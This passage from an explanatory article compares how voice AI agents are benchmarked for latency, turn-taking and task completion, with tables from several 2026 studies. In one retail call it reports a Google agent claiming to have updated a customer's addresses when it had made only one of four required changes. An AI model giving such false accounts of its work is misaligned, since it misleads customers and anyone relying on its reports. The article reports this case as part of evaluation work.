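Only the last row removes the effect of serving speed. The definition in the appendix does not specify how long a tick lasts in real time, so pauses while the caller's software is processing could give a service extra time to compute. Any distortion of response latency is probably small, because the caller's software does most of its processing before the caller speaks, not while the agent prepares an answer.

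If the service counts audio time and its stages run one after another, a tester could also use this dependence to separate the detector's wait from the rest of the delay by running the same calls at real time and at half speed. The difference between the two delays, 1,100 and 800 ms, is half of *W*, so *W* is 600 ms and *D* is 500 ms.

The paper's headline latency is the average of the time the agent takes to start answering and the time it takes to stop when the caller interrupts. OpenAI had the lowest average of the three services, 0.90 seconds, but it took 1.39 seconds to answer and 0.42 seconds to stop. xAI's service was the quickest to answer, at 1.15 seconds. A retailer that cares about how long callers wait should compare the services on time to answer.

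### How three services did

Ray and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5, Google's Gemini Live 2.5 Flash and xAI's Grok Voice Agent, all of which now have successors. In the clean condition, callers with American accents spoke over telephone-quality audio and did not interrupt. The realistic condition added other accents, background noise, lost audio, interruptions, backchannels and remarks to other people.

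| Service | All tasks, clean | All tasks, realistic | Retail, clean | Retail, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 51% | 38% | 48% | 39% |
| OpenAI | 49% | 35% | 71% | 45% |
| Google | 31% | 26% | 45% | 30% |

GPT-5, working in text with reasoning, completed 85% of all the tasks. Its lead over the voice models does not come only from working in text, because it is also a different model from any of them and can reason silently for as long as it needs. GPT-4.1, a text model without reasoning, completed 54%, only 3 points more than the best voice service in clean audio. Reasoning has since closed much of the gap with GPT-5. The best voice score rose from 30% for a model released in August 2025 to 67% for an xAI model with reasoning in April 2026, according to Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, the company's own account of the benchmark.

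xAI's lead over OpenAI is too small to mean much. When Ray and colleagues ran the retail tasks a second time, OpenAI's clean score over both runs was 67.5%, compared with 71% for the single run, so chance alone can shift a result by more than the 2 or 3 points between the two companies. OpenAI's lead in retail is much larger, and it would matter more to the retailer. Accents also affected the services very differently. On the retail tasks, adding accents alone cost xAI 18 points, OpenAI 11 and Google 1. The accents came from a speech synthesiser, and Ray and colleagues treat these results as indicative only.

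The next table shows how the agents behaved during the realistic calls. The interruption rate is how many times per 100 turns the agent spoke over an unfinished turn. The last three rows show how often the agent correctly ignored a sound.

| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer | 1.39 s | 1.43 s | 1.15 s |
| Time to stop when interrupted | 0.42 s | 0.86 s | 1.15 s |
| Turns answered | 100% | 81% | 91% |
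| Interruptions yielded to within 2 s | 100% | 56% | 75% |
| Interruption rate | 14 | 21 | 84 |
| Ignored backchannels | 2% | 85% | 93% |
| Ignored coughs and similar sounds | 5% | 34% | 58% |
| Ignored remarks to someone else | 10% | 45% | 21% |

OpenAI's service stopped quickly for interruptions, but it also stopped for nearly everything else, including 98% of backchannels. xAI's service responded fastest and spoke over callers far more than the others. One passage of the paper gives Google the lowest interruption rate, but the paper's results show that OpenAI's was lower.

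One retail call shows why it is worth testing speech and tasks together. A customer wanted to swap a jigsaw for an easier one and correct her address on two orders and her profile. Google's agent invented an email address before she had given any details, fell silent for 5 seconds after she interrupted, and answered "Sure, take your time" when she spoke to someone else. It then said it had updated the addresses on her orders, but it had made only one of the four required changes, the one to her profile. A turn-taking test could have caught the silence, which an offline test would miss, but not the false claim.

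The simulated caller also makes mistakes. Two reviewers went through 91 failed calls and blamed the caller for 14 of them. The caller is also more patient than a real customer. The agent's tools respond instantly, so τ-Voice does not show what an agent does while it waits for one. The freight agents typically took about a second longer when they used a tool.

### Version 2, and why GPT-Live needs a live caller

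Artificial Analysis runs its own tests with τ-Voice and reports versions 1.0 and 2.0 separately because their scores are not comparable. Version 1.0 uses the 278 tasks with GPT-4.1 as the caller. Version 2.0 uses 50 tasks from each of the three domains, with GPT-5.5 as the caller, and allows calls of up to 40 minutes. If the caller contradicts its instructions, the testers discard the call and rerun it, up to three times, which should remove some of the failures caused by the caller. A higher score in version 2.0 could therefore come from the new test rather than a better agent.

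For GPT-Live-1, version 2.0 follows Sierra's default settings and turns on real-time generation for the simulated caller. Artificial Analysis gives no reason, but OpenAI's documentation suggests one. OpenAI tells testers that a test program "cannot pause the clock between exchanges", because GPT-Live expects a continuous stream of audio. In its connection guide, OpenAI asks developers to send audio at the speed it was recorded and warns that sending a whole file at once does not simulate a live microphone. A simulated caller that paused for 1.5 seconds to prepare its reply would leave a gap in that stream.

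It is unclear how GPT-Live would handle a gap in the audio. According to OpenAI's guide to managing sessions, a session's timeline can stop, which suggests that it may follow the audio instead of the wall clock. But the text model behind GPT-Live works in real time. If it needed 3 seconds for a lookup and the test program paused the audio for 1.5 of them, only 1.5 seconds of simulated time would pass before the result arrived, and GPT-Live would appear faster than it is for customers. GPT-Live's audio also lacks timestamps, so a test program can place it on the timeline only by its arrival time. An outside tester therefore has no reliable way to run the whole service on a simulated clock.

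OpenAI could presumably test its models without a live clock on its own servers, and anyone can do it with a model whose weights are public. Moshi processes audio in steps of 80 ms, so a tester could run one step and wait for it to finish before supplying the next 80 ms of audio. If Moshi started to answer three steps after the user stopped, its latency would be 240 ms on any computer. This would compare the models themselves, but a model that needed 500 ms to compute each step would score as well as one that needed 50 ms, even though the slower model could never hold a live conversation.

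Running the caller live also has drawbacks. The caller must respond quickly, so OpenAI's test program uses a second GPT-Live session, backed by a small text model, for this role. The program also buffers up to 400 ms of speech to smooth playback, and OpenAI notes that the resulting latency does not measure the model alone.

In version 2.0, GPT-Live-1 also gets extra instructions to pass reasoning and tool calls to its background model, GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6 Sol. Its score therefore reflects both models together, as does its reported first place on Tau3, the wider suite that includes τ-Voice. A large lead in completed tasks would still be meaningful, since the caller's pace probably has little effect on the final state of a database, but a lead of a few points could come from the different setup.

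| Method | What it holds equal | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| One recording, complete answer (Big Bench Audio) | The question, the voice and unlimited time to answer | Delay, false starts, interruptions and how well the model does when it has to hurry |
| Fixed history, last reply scored (Audio MultiChallenge) | The whole conversation up to the last turn | The same, plus the effect of the model's own earlier mistakes and any faults in its speech |
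| Simulated time with a hosted service (τ-Voice) | The tasks, the tools and the caller's rules, whatever time the caller's software needs | Slow tools, impatient callers and how much of the latency comes from the provider's servers |
| Simulated time with a model the tester runs step by step | The same, and the speed of the computer and network | Whether the model can keep up with live speech |
| Live simulated caller (GPT-Live-1 in τ-Voice 2.0) | The tasks and the tools | How much of the result comes from the network, the servers, the caller's pace or the extra instructions |

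## Comparing live systems on equal terms

GPT-Live needs a live caller, so a tester cannot remove the effects of the network, the provider's servers or the time of day from its results. The tester can still run the same test on every service and record whatever differed. *InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) runs seven systems through one test program and lists the ways the systems were still treated differently.

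### One recorded caller for seven systems

The user's audio is the easiest thing to keep the same across systems. He et al., at AveraLabs, used a speech synthesiser to make one recording of each of the user's lines. Their program streams the same recordings to every system in real time, records both sides on one timeline and scores the result. They tested three hosted services (GPT-Live with GPT-5.5 behind it, GPT-Realtime-2.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live) and three open models that they ran on their own machines (Moshi, PersonaPlex and Freeze-Omni). They also simulated a cascade offline with an assumed delay.

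Apart from one extra counting game, the 221 items fall into four groups:

- 140 timing items cover finished turns, pauses inside a sentence, interruptions, backchannels from the user, and long stories during which the system should murmur now and then.
- 50 spoken tasks include logic puzzles, countdowns, correcting the user's grammar and staying quiet while the user thinks aloud.
- 20 items ask for a whisper or contain a very soft or very loud request.
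- 10 conversations of 22 to 24 turns contain 52 questions that check whether the system's answers fit what the user has said. In one, the user asks which shop to go to without ever having named one.

| System | Timing | Spoken tasks | Whisper and volume | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live | 86% | 68% | 55% | 85% |
| Gemini Live | 77% | 72% | 75% | 88% |
| GPT-Realtime | 70% | 70% | 35% | 67% |
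| PersonaPlex | 68% | 18% | 35% | 30% |
| Freeze-Omni | 57% | 8% | 15% | 35% |
| Cascade | 49% | 76% | 40% | 75% |
| Moshi | 41% | 6% | 15% | 14% |

The table uses 1,519 graded runs, 28 fewer than a complete set. Most of the missing runs were for items that some systems were tested on only in an earlier session, which the researchers excluded.

Identical audio can still favour one system. Most of the lines came from a single synthetic voice, and *DuplexWorld* (2026), another test with synthetic callers, reports that systems did not perform equally across its voices. Some setups failed to detect some of the callers. A retailer should therefore play each service the same several voices.

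### The moment of interruption

He and colleagues meant to interrupt each answer about 3 seconds in. For three systems, the program interrupted once it had received 3 seconds of speech. But these systems send speech faster than it plays, so the interruption came when only the first few words had been audible. For three others, the program interrupted at a time fixed before the run.

| System | Median time into the answer | Interruptions handled |
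|---|---|---|
| Freeze-Omni | 0.45 s | 73% |
| GPT-Realtime | 0.48 s | 90% |
| Gemini Live | 0.84 s | 100% |
| Cascade | 1.64 s | 23% |
| PersonaPlex | 2.44 s | 93% |
| Moshi | 2.73 s | 36% |
| GPT-Live | 2.88 s | 93% |

When interruptions came at different points in one system's answers, the timing made little difference. Gemini Live handled all 23 interruptions that came in the first second of its answer and all 6 that came later. Still, the researchers warn against comparing the interruption scores directly, because an interruption after two words is a different test from one after two sentences.

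The remedy is to count speech that has played instead of speech that has arrived. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from Tencent, does this with a simulated caller. Its program transcribes the agent's speech as it plays and can interrupt once a particular piece of information has played. The caller's scripted actions came at the planned stage in all but one of 700 conversations across five services.

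Knowing exactly what the caller had heard also made it possible to check whether the agents finished interrupted five-item reports, as they had been told to. GPT-Live left out 3.5% of the items, Grok Voice 3.0 left out 23% and GPT-Realtime-2 left out 79%. An agent that treats speech as delivered once it has been sent will skip items that the caller never heard.

### Instructions

InteractionBench gave the three hosted services the same written instruction, which was to keep replies short and, if the user wanted grammar corrected, to "jump in and correct mistakes as you hear them". It told PersonaPlex only to be a friendly assistant and reply in English, and gave Freeze-Omni a longer instruction to avoid Chinese. Moshi received no instruction because it does not accept written instructions.

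The sentence about grammar may have made the hosted services more likely to speak during the user's turn. GPT-Live sometimes responded to a pause with a remark such as "You don't need a comma", although nobody had asked for corrections. The researchers did not rerun the services without that sentence, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Giving every model the same instructions would not be enough for a fair comparison, because a model may depend on the instructions used in its training. JSALT's retrained version of PersonaPlex answered only 24% of finished turns when run with the benchmark's usual role descriptions and one of PersonaPlex's standard voices. With the voice and the kind of role used in its training, it answered 86% but also spoke during 12% of the synthetic pauses. Because the voice and instructions changed together, these runs do not separate their effects.

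A tester could run every service twice, once with a common instruction and once with the wording its provider recommends. If the ranking changes between runs, it depends partly on the instructions. The retailer would care most about the second run, because it will write instructions to suit whichever service it buys.

### Turn-detection settings

The cascade, Gemini Live and GPT-Realtime all ended a turn after 0.5 seconds of silence. The pauses in the test lasted 1.5 seconds, so all three detectors should have treated every pause as the end of the turn, but their scores differ widely.

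| System | Median reply time after a finished turn | Pauses passed |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 1,050 ms | 0 of 30 |
| Gemini Live | 1,115 ms | 13 of 28 |
| GPT-Realtime | 1,460 ms | 26 of 30 |

A system fails a pause item if its speech starts before the user resumes. The cascade replied about a second into each silence, so it failed every pause item. GPT-Realtime usually took almost the full 1.5 seconds to reply, so the user had often resumed before any reply was due, and a service may drop a reply when it detects new speech. GPT-Realtime therefore probably appears best at waiting through pauses because it is the slowest of the three. The published medians fit this explanation but do not prove it. Gemini Live's detector also ran at high sensitivity, which could account for some of its false starts.

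Matching the silence settings therefore does not make detectors equal. Leaving every service at its defaults, as He, Zhao and colleagues mostly did, at least shows what a developer gets without tuning. Comparing the services at several operating points would be fairer but takes more calls. GPT-Live normally has no silence setting to vary, so it would have only one point in that comparison.

### Connection and region

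He, Xu and colleagues routed traffic to all three hosted services through the same proxy, a relay computer between the test program and the providers. This equalises only the first part of the route, because each provider's servers may be at a different distance from the proxy. Traffic to the open models did not cross a network.

GPT-Live was the only service whose server reported times for its own speech, so the researchers could time each of its answers both by the server's clock and by when the speech reached the test program. In the timing items, the speech arrived a median of 1.47 seconds after the time the server reported. The turn-taking rule accepts a reply that starts between 50 ms before and 2,500 ms after the end of the user's last word.

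Suppose GPT-Live starts an answer 300 ms before the user finishes speaking, by its server's clock. That is outside the window, so the rule counts it as a false start. The test program receives the same answer 1,470 ms later, which is 1,170 ms after the end of the turn, so the answer passes by the test program's clock. This case is typical, as GPT-Live started 100 to 500 ms early by the server's clock in 21 of the 30 items.

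With this delay, any answer that the model starts between 1,520 ms before and 1,030 ms after the end of the turn passes. An answer started 1,200 ms after the end of the turn would reach the user at 2,670 ms and fail as too late. The rule therefore rewards a model for starting early, while an open model running next to the test program gets no such advantage.

The effect is even stronger with pauses. If GPT-Live starts speaking 400 ms into a 1,500 ms pause, its voice arrives 1,870 ms after the pause began, 370 ms after the user resumes talking. The pause rule counts only speech that starts during the pause, so it misses this reply. The user might well hear the agent talk over the rest of their sentence.

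| Timing items passed by GPT-Live | Where the user hears it | By the server's clock |
|---|---|---|
| Finished turns | 29 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Pauses | 23 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Interruptions | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Backchannels from the user | 29 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Murmuring during a story | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| All timing items | 86% | 56% |

The two totals measure different things. The researchers attribute the delay to the network and buffering, but the freight study found a delay of about 1.4 seconds without such a proxy, and little of it came from the network. Most of the delay probably arises inside OpenAI's service, so a better connection would not remove it. The 86% therefore reasonably describes what users would hear today, apart from the overlaps that the pause rule misses. The 56% reflects the model's tendency to start early, which callers would notice if OpenAI made the service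 faster.

The server's clock ran fast, as it had in the freight calls, so the researchers used it only for the short timing items. They also had to correct the client timeline, because GPT-Live sends no audio during silences and the program had at first played the audio pieces back to back. After the correction, the pause score could be from 21 to 23 out of 30, a small uncertainty compared with the drop to 2.

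OpenAI and Google publish no such times for GPT-Realtime and Gemini Live, so outsiders can't tell how many of these models' well-timed answers began too early but arrived late enough to pass. Ranking GPT-Live's 56% against their scores would be unfair because their scores still benefit from delay. For the same reason, their scores don't show that the models wait for users to finish.

A tester can still find out how much a score depends on delay by moving the recorded answers earlier by several plausible amounts and scoring them again. Gemini Live's median reply came 1,115 ms after the user finished. If the delay was 1,000 ms, the answer started 115 ms after the user finished and still passes, but if it was 1,200 ms, the answer started 85 ms before the user finished and fails. This works only for a single exchange, because in longer conversations when one answer arrives affects when the user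 speaks next.

Longer pauses also help catch false starts. A false start that begins *s* after the user goes quiet and takes *d* to arrive is audible within the pause only if the pause lasts longer than *s* + *d*. Catching a false start that GPT-Live begins after 400 ms would require a pause of more than 1.87 seconds.

For the retailer, an equal connection means testing every service from the place where the retailer's calls enter the internet, probably its telephone company's equipment, and letting each provider use its nearest server. A service with no servers nearby would rightly score worse.

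### Hardware and time of day

Testers can keep the hardware the same only for models that run on their own machines. Hu and colleagues left the full delay out of one comparison because some of their back models ran locally and others ran through cloud services.

*The ICASSP 2026 HumDial Challenge* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which every entry ran in a standard software environment on the same type of GPU, an NVIDIA RTX A6000. Professional actors recorded the Chinese and English test conversations from scripts. Some conversations test whether a system responds to an interruption, such as a correction or a change of topic. Others test "rejection", the ability to ignore backchannels, pauses, other people's voices and remarks meant for someone else.

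Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Duplex Interaction in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, give the latency rules. For interruptions, the organisers measured three times: how long the system took to stop, how long it took to answer the interruption, and how long it had taken to answer the user's first question. For rejections, they measured only the time to answer the user's real question, and only when the system had ignored the distraction. Averaging these gives a single delay, *L*, and the ranking uses two formulas:

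delay score = 100 − 40 × ln(*L* / *L*min) / ln(*L*base / *L*min)

final score = 0.4 × interruption score + 0.4 × rejection score + 0.2 × delay score

*L*min is the delay of the fastest entry, which gets 100 points, and *L*base is the delay of the organisers' baseline system, which gets 60.

| System | Interruption | Rejection | Delay | Delay score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie_asr (first place) | 79.3 | 72.2 | 1.260 s | 79.9 | 76.6 |
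| Badcat (second place) | 89.7 | 57.8 | 1.632 s | 72.6 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 (added later) | 79.8 | 36.5 | 1.301 s | 79.0 | 62.3 |
| Unity Squad (late entry) | 68.5 | 51.2 | 1.876 s | 68.6 | 61.6 |
| RhythmSense (fourth place) | 77.4 | 38.6 | 1.577 s | 73.5 | 61.1 |
| Baseline | 75.9 | 35.2 | 2.531 s | 60.0 | 56.4 |
| HelloWorld (seventh place) | 51.3 | 36.3 | 0.624 s | 100.0 | 55.0 |

Cookie_asr's delay is 2.02 times the fastest, and the baseline's is 4.06 times. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 0.703 and 1.400, and the first divided by the second is 0.502, so the delay score is 100 − 40 × 0.502, or 79.9. The final score is 31.7 + 28.9 + 16.0, or 76.6. Halving a system's delay adds about 4 points to its final score, as much as raising its interruption score by 10.

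One weakness is that every delay score depends on the fastest entry, even if that entry performs badly overall. HelloWorld set the scale for every system despite finishing below the baseline. Without it, the next fastest delay, 1.127 seconds, would set the scale. RhythmSense would then score 63.1 and Unity Squad 62.8, reversing their order with no change to either system.

The challenge's delays are easier to interpret than those of hosted services because entrants ran on the same type of GPU, so none gained speed from better hardware. The delays do not show how a system would run on other hardware or with many callers at once. Gemini 2.5 is closed and runs on Google's servers, so its delay also includes factors that the organisers could not control. Later papers also use the challenge's scoring formula. *AdaptDuplex* (2026) reports a final score of 69.6, but this can be placed in the challenge's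 ranking only if the new system ran on the same type of GPU and its score was calculated with the same fastest delay.

Testers of hosted services share the provider's hardware with other customers, so they can only make sure that each service is tested under similar conditions. He, Xu and colleagues recorded six of their systems between 17 and 31 August and GPT-Live on 11 September, the day after OpenAI opened it to developers. This gap has the same drawback as the one in the freight study. The retailer could avoid it by calling each service once every ten minutes, in random order, from eight in the morning to eight in the evening. Three services would need 72 rounds and 216 calls a day, and each would be tested equally in busy and quiet hours.

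### A caller who adapts to the system

Recorded calls are prone to conversation drift, which is why Gosai and colleagues kept the whole history fixed in *Audio MultiChallenge*. An adaptive caller avoids drift by listening to the agent and responding.

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-Realtime as the caller, or examiner. Each test has a role and a series of goals. To book a dinner, for example, the examiner asks for a table tonight or tomorrow, gives the number of guests, then a name and telephone number, and asks for confirmation. It moves on only when the system has dealt with the current step, and otherwise rephrases the request. In other tests, the examiner changes its mind, refers back to something as "the quieter one", or makes unsafe requests. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 5. On 120 sessions, its scores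 correlated moderately with those of human raters (0.59 to 0.69).

The examiner has two paces. At the slow pace, it speaks only after the system finishes or pauses for a long time. At the fast pace, it may interrupt as soon as a step is complete. The table shows the scores for keeping track of what the examiner was referring to.

| System | Fast examiner | Slow examiner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 4.51 | 4.12 |
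| Moshi | 2.76 | 3.84 |
| Freeze-Omni | 2.62 | 2.86 |

GPT-Realtime leads Moshi by 1.75 points with the fast examiner and by 0.28 with the slow one. The examiner here is also GPT-Realtime, so its way of speaking may have given GPT-Realtime an advantage.

*M3-DuplexBench* raises the broader objection that an adaptive examiner leads each system through a different conversation, which makes fine-grained comparisons difficult. Suppose one agent books the table in four exchanges, while another misunderstands the date and has to hear it three times. The second agent's conversation is longer and gives it more chances to fail, so the difference in their scores combines the first mistake with everything that followed from it.

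In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) had three open full-duplex models talk to themselves and to each other in 7,560 one-minute conversations. The model accounted for 74% of the variation in how often it cut into pauses, but its partner accounted for 65% of the variation in how often the model took the turn when its partner finished speaking. The percentages would change with other models, but they suggest that much of a turn-taking score could depend on how a single examiner ends its turns.

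Adaptive callers may also not behave as their designers intended. *Prompts versus Rules* (Wang, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the telephone software company Dialpad, examined 20 calls made by the simulated caller from τ-Voice. The caller interrupted 219 times in 346 agent turns. It gave only 13 backchannels in 1,277 opportunities, although its instructions asked for roughly one for every four to six sentences of extended speech. The researchers propose replacing a language model's judgement with fixed rules, but they tuned those rules to one agent's rhythm of speech and warn that the settings may not carry over to a faster or slower agent.

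Fixed recordings can also make a system look worse than it would with a caller who responds to what it says, because the recorded lines may not fit the system's earlier replies. *M3-DuplexBench* tested models on the same recorded user lines with two sets of earlier replies, the model's own and those from the original conversation. With the original replies, PersonaPlex's score for correct answers rose from 25.5 to 33.0 out of 100, and all six models tested for timing were better at distinguishing finished turns from pauses.

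Playing the same audio to every model may not give each one the same test. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *DuplexLedger*, played the same material to five models but triggered each interruption and backchannel only while the model was speaking. Moshi received 45% of the planned challenges and PersonaPlex 94%. A model that says little receives few challenges, so its score covers a smaller and possibly easier set.

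The retailer can use both kinds of caller. Recordings suit short tests of finished turns, pauses and interruptions, where the caller's next line hardly depends on the agent's answer. For whole calls, He, Zhao and colleagues offer a useful compromise. They fix the task and the moments when the caller changes a request or interrupts, and a language model answers the agent's questions in between. The model answered all 92 questions the agents asked. Each service is then tested on the same important events, though the conversations around them differ.

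### What to publish with a comparison

Since no live test holds everything equal, readers need a record of what the tester did. JSALT's published test runs are a good example, listing the exact model, voice, instructions, random seed (a number that lets others repeat the model's random choices) and date of each run, with a note on anything unusual.

| Entry | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact name, plus the background model and its reasoning level |
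| Date | The day and hours of every run, not only the month |
| Region | Where the test computer was, and which provider server it reached if known |
| Connection | WebRTC, WebSocket or telephone, and any proxy |
| Settings | Silence length, sensitivity, voice, and every default left in place |
| Instructions | The full text given to each system |
| Caller | The recordings, or the caller's model and instructions, and how many planned events actually happened |
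| Timing | Where the clock started and stopped |
| Hardware, for open models | The GPU, and how many conversations it handled at once |
| Excluded calls | How many, from which system and why |
| Number of runs | For each system and each kind of test |

The test program should save these details automatically. He, Xu and colleagues did not keep the launch options for their runs, so they cannot recover the pacing used for Moshi and PersonaPlex in the long conversations. They do report seven verdicts that they corrected by hand. Chang and colleagues name the GPU and software versions, and say that they used one conversation and that their computing times exclude transport and playback.

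The number of runs matters because small tests produce rankings by chance. In *MTR-DuplexBench* (2025), a test of longer conversations, the researchers ran each experiment once. GPT-Live passed 34 of the 50 spoken tasks in InteractionBench, a share *p* of 0.68. He, Xu and colleagues calculated its 95% confidence interval with Wilson's formula, which works well for small samples:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

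Here *n* is 50 and *z* is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence:

1. The first part is 0.68 + 0.038, or 0.718.
2. The square root is 0.0688, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 0.135.
3. The denominator is 1.077.
4. The interval runs from (0.718 − 0.135) / 1.077 to (0.718 + 0.135) / 1.077, or from 54% to 79%.

The cascade had the best score, passing 38 of 50 tasks, with an interval from 63% to 86%. That interval overlaps heavily with the interval for a system that passed 34, but overlap alone does not prove that two systems are equal, so the difference is a better comparison. The cascade leads by 8 points, with a 95% interval from about 10 points behind to 26 points ahead if the two sets of results are independent. Four systems scored between 34 and 38, and 50 tasks are too few to rank them. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 68% and 76% would require about 490 tasks per system.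 Moshi passed 3 of 50, with an interval from 2% to 16%, so 50 tasks were enough to separate it from the leaders.

A confidence interval covers only chance variation, not the effect of how the test is scored. GPT-Live passed 121 of 140 timing items, with an interval from 80% to 91%, but scoring the same recordings by the server's clock gives a pass rate of 56%.

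## Weighing speed against correct answers

The retailer may find that the fastest service to respond also gets more orders wrong. Its choice then depends on how it combines speed and accuracy, and different methods can lead it to choose different services from the same results.

### Requests that need several tools

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen et al., 2026) measures speed and correctness on the same 100 spoken requests. Twelve people recorded them, mostly with built-in microphones in ordinary rooms. The speakers knew the scenario but had no script, so they hesitated, restarted sentences and sometimes changed their minds. After the request, each recording continues with 30 seconds of the room's background sound, as a live call would.

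The requests concerned travel, banking, housing and online orders. Judging from the reported rates, 36 were easy and needed one tool, 34 were medium and needed two, and 30 were hard and needed several. The tools were small local programs that returned fixed results immediately, so none of the measured delay came from lookups. A request counted as completed if the system called exactly the expected tools with every detail right.

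Six systems received the same audio through LiveKit's framework. GPT-Realtime was version 1.5, and the cascade combined Whisper, GPT-4o and OpenAI's speech synthesiser. The times in the table are averages taken from the test's logs, measured from the end of the user's speech. The paper doesn't say whether the logs record when the agent's speech was sent or when it would have reached a listener.

| System | Completed | Answered | First sound | First tool call | First content | Interrupted the user | Used a filler |
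|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60% | 96% | 6.36 s | 3.89 s | 6.89 s | 13.5% | 16.9% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 78% | 3.95 s | 2.21 s | 4.25 s | 19.2% | 31.7% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49% | 92% | 7.03 s | 4.61 s | 7.26 s | 14.1% | 8.9% |
| Cascade | 45% | 100% | 8.78 s | 3.15 s | 10.12 s | 33.0% | 26.9% |
| Grok | 43% | 94% | 5.97 s | 0.63 s | 6.65 s | 25.5% | 44.3% |
| Ultravox 0.7 | 41% | 96% | 3.88 s | 6.01 s | 8.40 s | 47.9% | 88.0% |

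Even the fastest average is well over the retailer's 3-second limit. Requests that use several tools need several rounds of processing, and background noise may have made some detectors wait longer, but the results do not show how much delay each added.

Gemini Live 3.1 was much faster than GPT-Realtime and completed only 6 fewer requests. With 100 recordings, and treating the two sets of results as independent, the 95% interval for that difference runs from 8 points in Gemini's favor to 20 points in GPT-Realtime's favor, so the test does not establish which is more accurate.

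Gemini Live 3.1 also left 22 requests unanswered: 8 medium and 14 hard. In 19 of them, it called tools and then said nothing. A retail customer might hear silence after the agent had changed the delivery, and ask for the change again. Gemini's 4.25-second average looks better than it should because it leaves out nearly half of the hard requests, while GPT-Realtime's average covers almost all of them. A fairer comparison would use only the requests that both systems answered.

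### Quick to speak, slow to answer

Ultravox had the shortest time to first sound of the six systems, but only the cascade took longer to reach the content of its response. Ultravox opened 88% of its responses with a filler such as "Let me check on that", and usually called its first tool only afterward. Its content came an average of 4.5 seconds after its first sound, compared with 0.5 seconds for GPT-Realtime.

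A filler can make a wait feel shorter, but Ultravox said many of its fillers before the user had finished speaking. It interrupted the user in almost half of the requests it answered. In one request, the user was still correcting the destination and date of a flight when Ultravox said it would update a passport number.

Starting work early does not have to cause interruptions. Grok called a tool before the user had finished in 41.6% of cases, compared with 23.2% for Ultravox, but it interrupted about half as often because it usually produced no speech while it worked.

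Early tool calls carry a different risk, because a system can act on details that the user then changes. In one hard request, a user asked clearly for a currency conversion, a change to a card's automatic payments and a list of card benefits. Gemini Live 3.1 answered correctly after 3.92 seconds and GPT-Realtime after 9.20. In another, a user changed a flight's destination from Rome to Milan and its date from 1 to 3 June. Gemini Live 3.1 called its tool 2.27 seconds before the user stopped speaking and searched for Rome. GPT-Realtime waited, and was the only system to get the tools, the details and the spoken answer correct.

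Across all requests with such corrections, GPT-Realtime completed 59%, Gemini Live 3.1 35% and the cascade 18%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the cascade's recogniser may finalise the original words before the correction arrives, so the correction never reaches the language model.

### Separate columns and a frontier

The simplest way to present such results is in separate columns, as in the table above. This shows that Gemini Live 3.1 is fast but sometimes silent, which a single score would hide. However, the columns alone do not determine which system to choose.

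A tester can narrow the choice without deciding how much a second is worth by keeping only the systems on the frontier, which are those that no other system dominates. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. On completed requests and time to first content, Gemini Live 3.1 dominates Gemini Live 2.5, Grok, Ultravox and the cascade, since it completed more requests than each of them and delivered its first content sooner. GPT-Realtime is also on the frontier because it completed the most requests. The retailer would then choose between these two systems.

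Which systems are on the frontier depends on the measures the tester includes. Adding the share of requests answered brings back the cascade, which answered all of them, and Grok, which answered more than Gemini Live 3.1 and was 240 ms faster than GPT-Realtime. That is less than the 300 ms difference the retailer cares about, so a frontier that ignored such small gaps would drop Grok again. Adding time to first sound brings back Ultravox, and adding the filler rate brings back Gemini Live 2.5. All six systems are then on the frontier, so it no longer helps the tester choose between them. A tester should therefore include only a few measures that matter to callers.

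A frontier also treats estimates as exact. GPT-Realtime's place on it rests on a 6-point lead that could be due to chance.

### Counting late answers as wrong

A test can combine speed and accuracy in one score by setting a deadline and counting only correct answers that arrive in time. Buyers can understand this score because it is the share of requests that the agent handled correctly within, for example, 5 seconds. Silence counts as a failure, so a system cannot raise its score by skipping hard requests.

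Lin and colleagues give individual times for the two hard requests described above. The table shows how many of the two each system answered correctly by three deadlines. A correct answer required the right tools, the right details and the right spoken answer.

| Deadline | GPT-Realtime | Gemini Live 3.1 | Gemini Live 2.5 | Grok | Ultravox | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
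| 5 seconds | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 seconds | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Two requests are far too few to rank the systems, but they show how the deadline affects the order. The paper reports only average times for all 100 requests, so readers can't build the same table for the full set. With no deadline, GPT-Realtime scores 60% and Gemini Live 3.1 scores 54%. Gemini Live 3.1 would probably lead with a short deadline, but the averages don't show the deadline at which the order changes.

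Suppose service A answers ten questions in 4 seconds each, while service B answers nine in 3 seconds each and one in 13. Both average 4 seconds. With a deadline of 3.5 seconds, A answers none on time and B answers nine. With a deadline of 5 seconds, A answers all ten on time and B still answers nine.

For each request, the tester has to record the delay and whether the answer was correct, and publish the two together, because the slow answers may be the correct ones. If 60% of a system's answers are correct and 50% are on time, the share that are both could be anywhere from 10% to 50%.

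The vendor Ultravox (2026) tested its own model and two competitors on a multi-turn benchmark and reported both the median and longest delays. Gemini Live's median delay was 2.6 seconds, but its longest was 30 seconds. Ultravox's model came first on this benchmark with 97.7% accuracy, although it completed the fewest requests in the test by Lin and colleagues. The two tests involve different tasks, so a buyer should trust the one closer to its own calls.

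### Accuracy against experience in EVA

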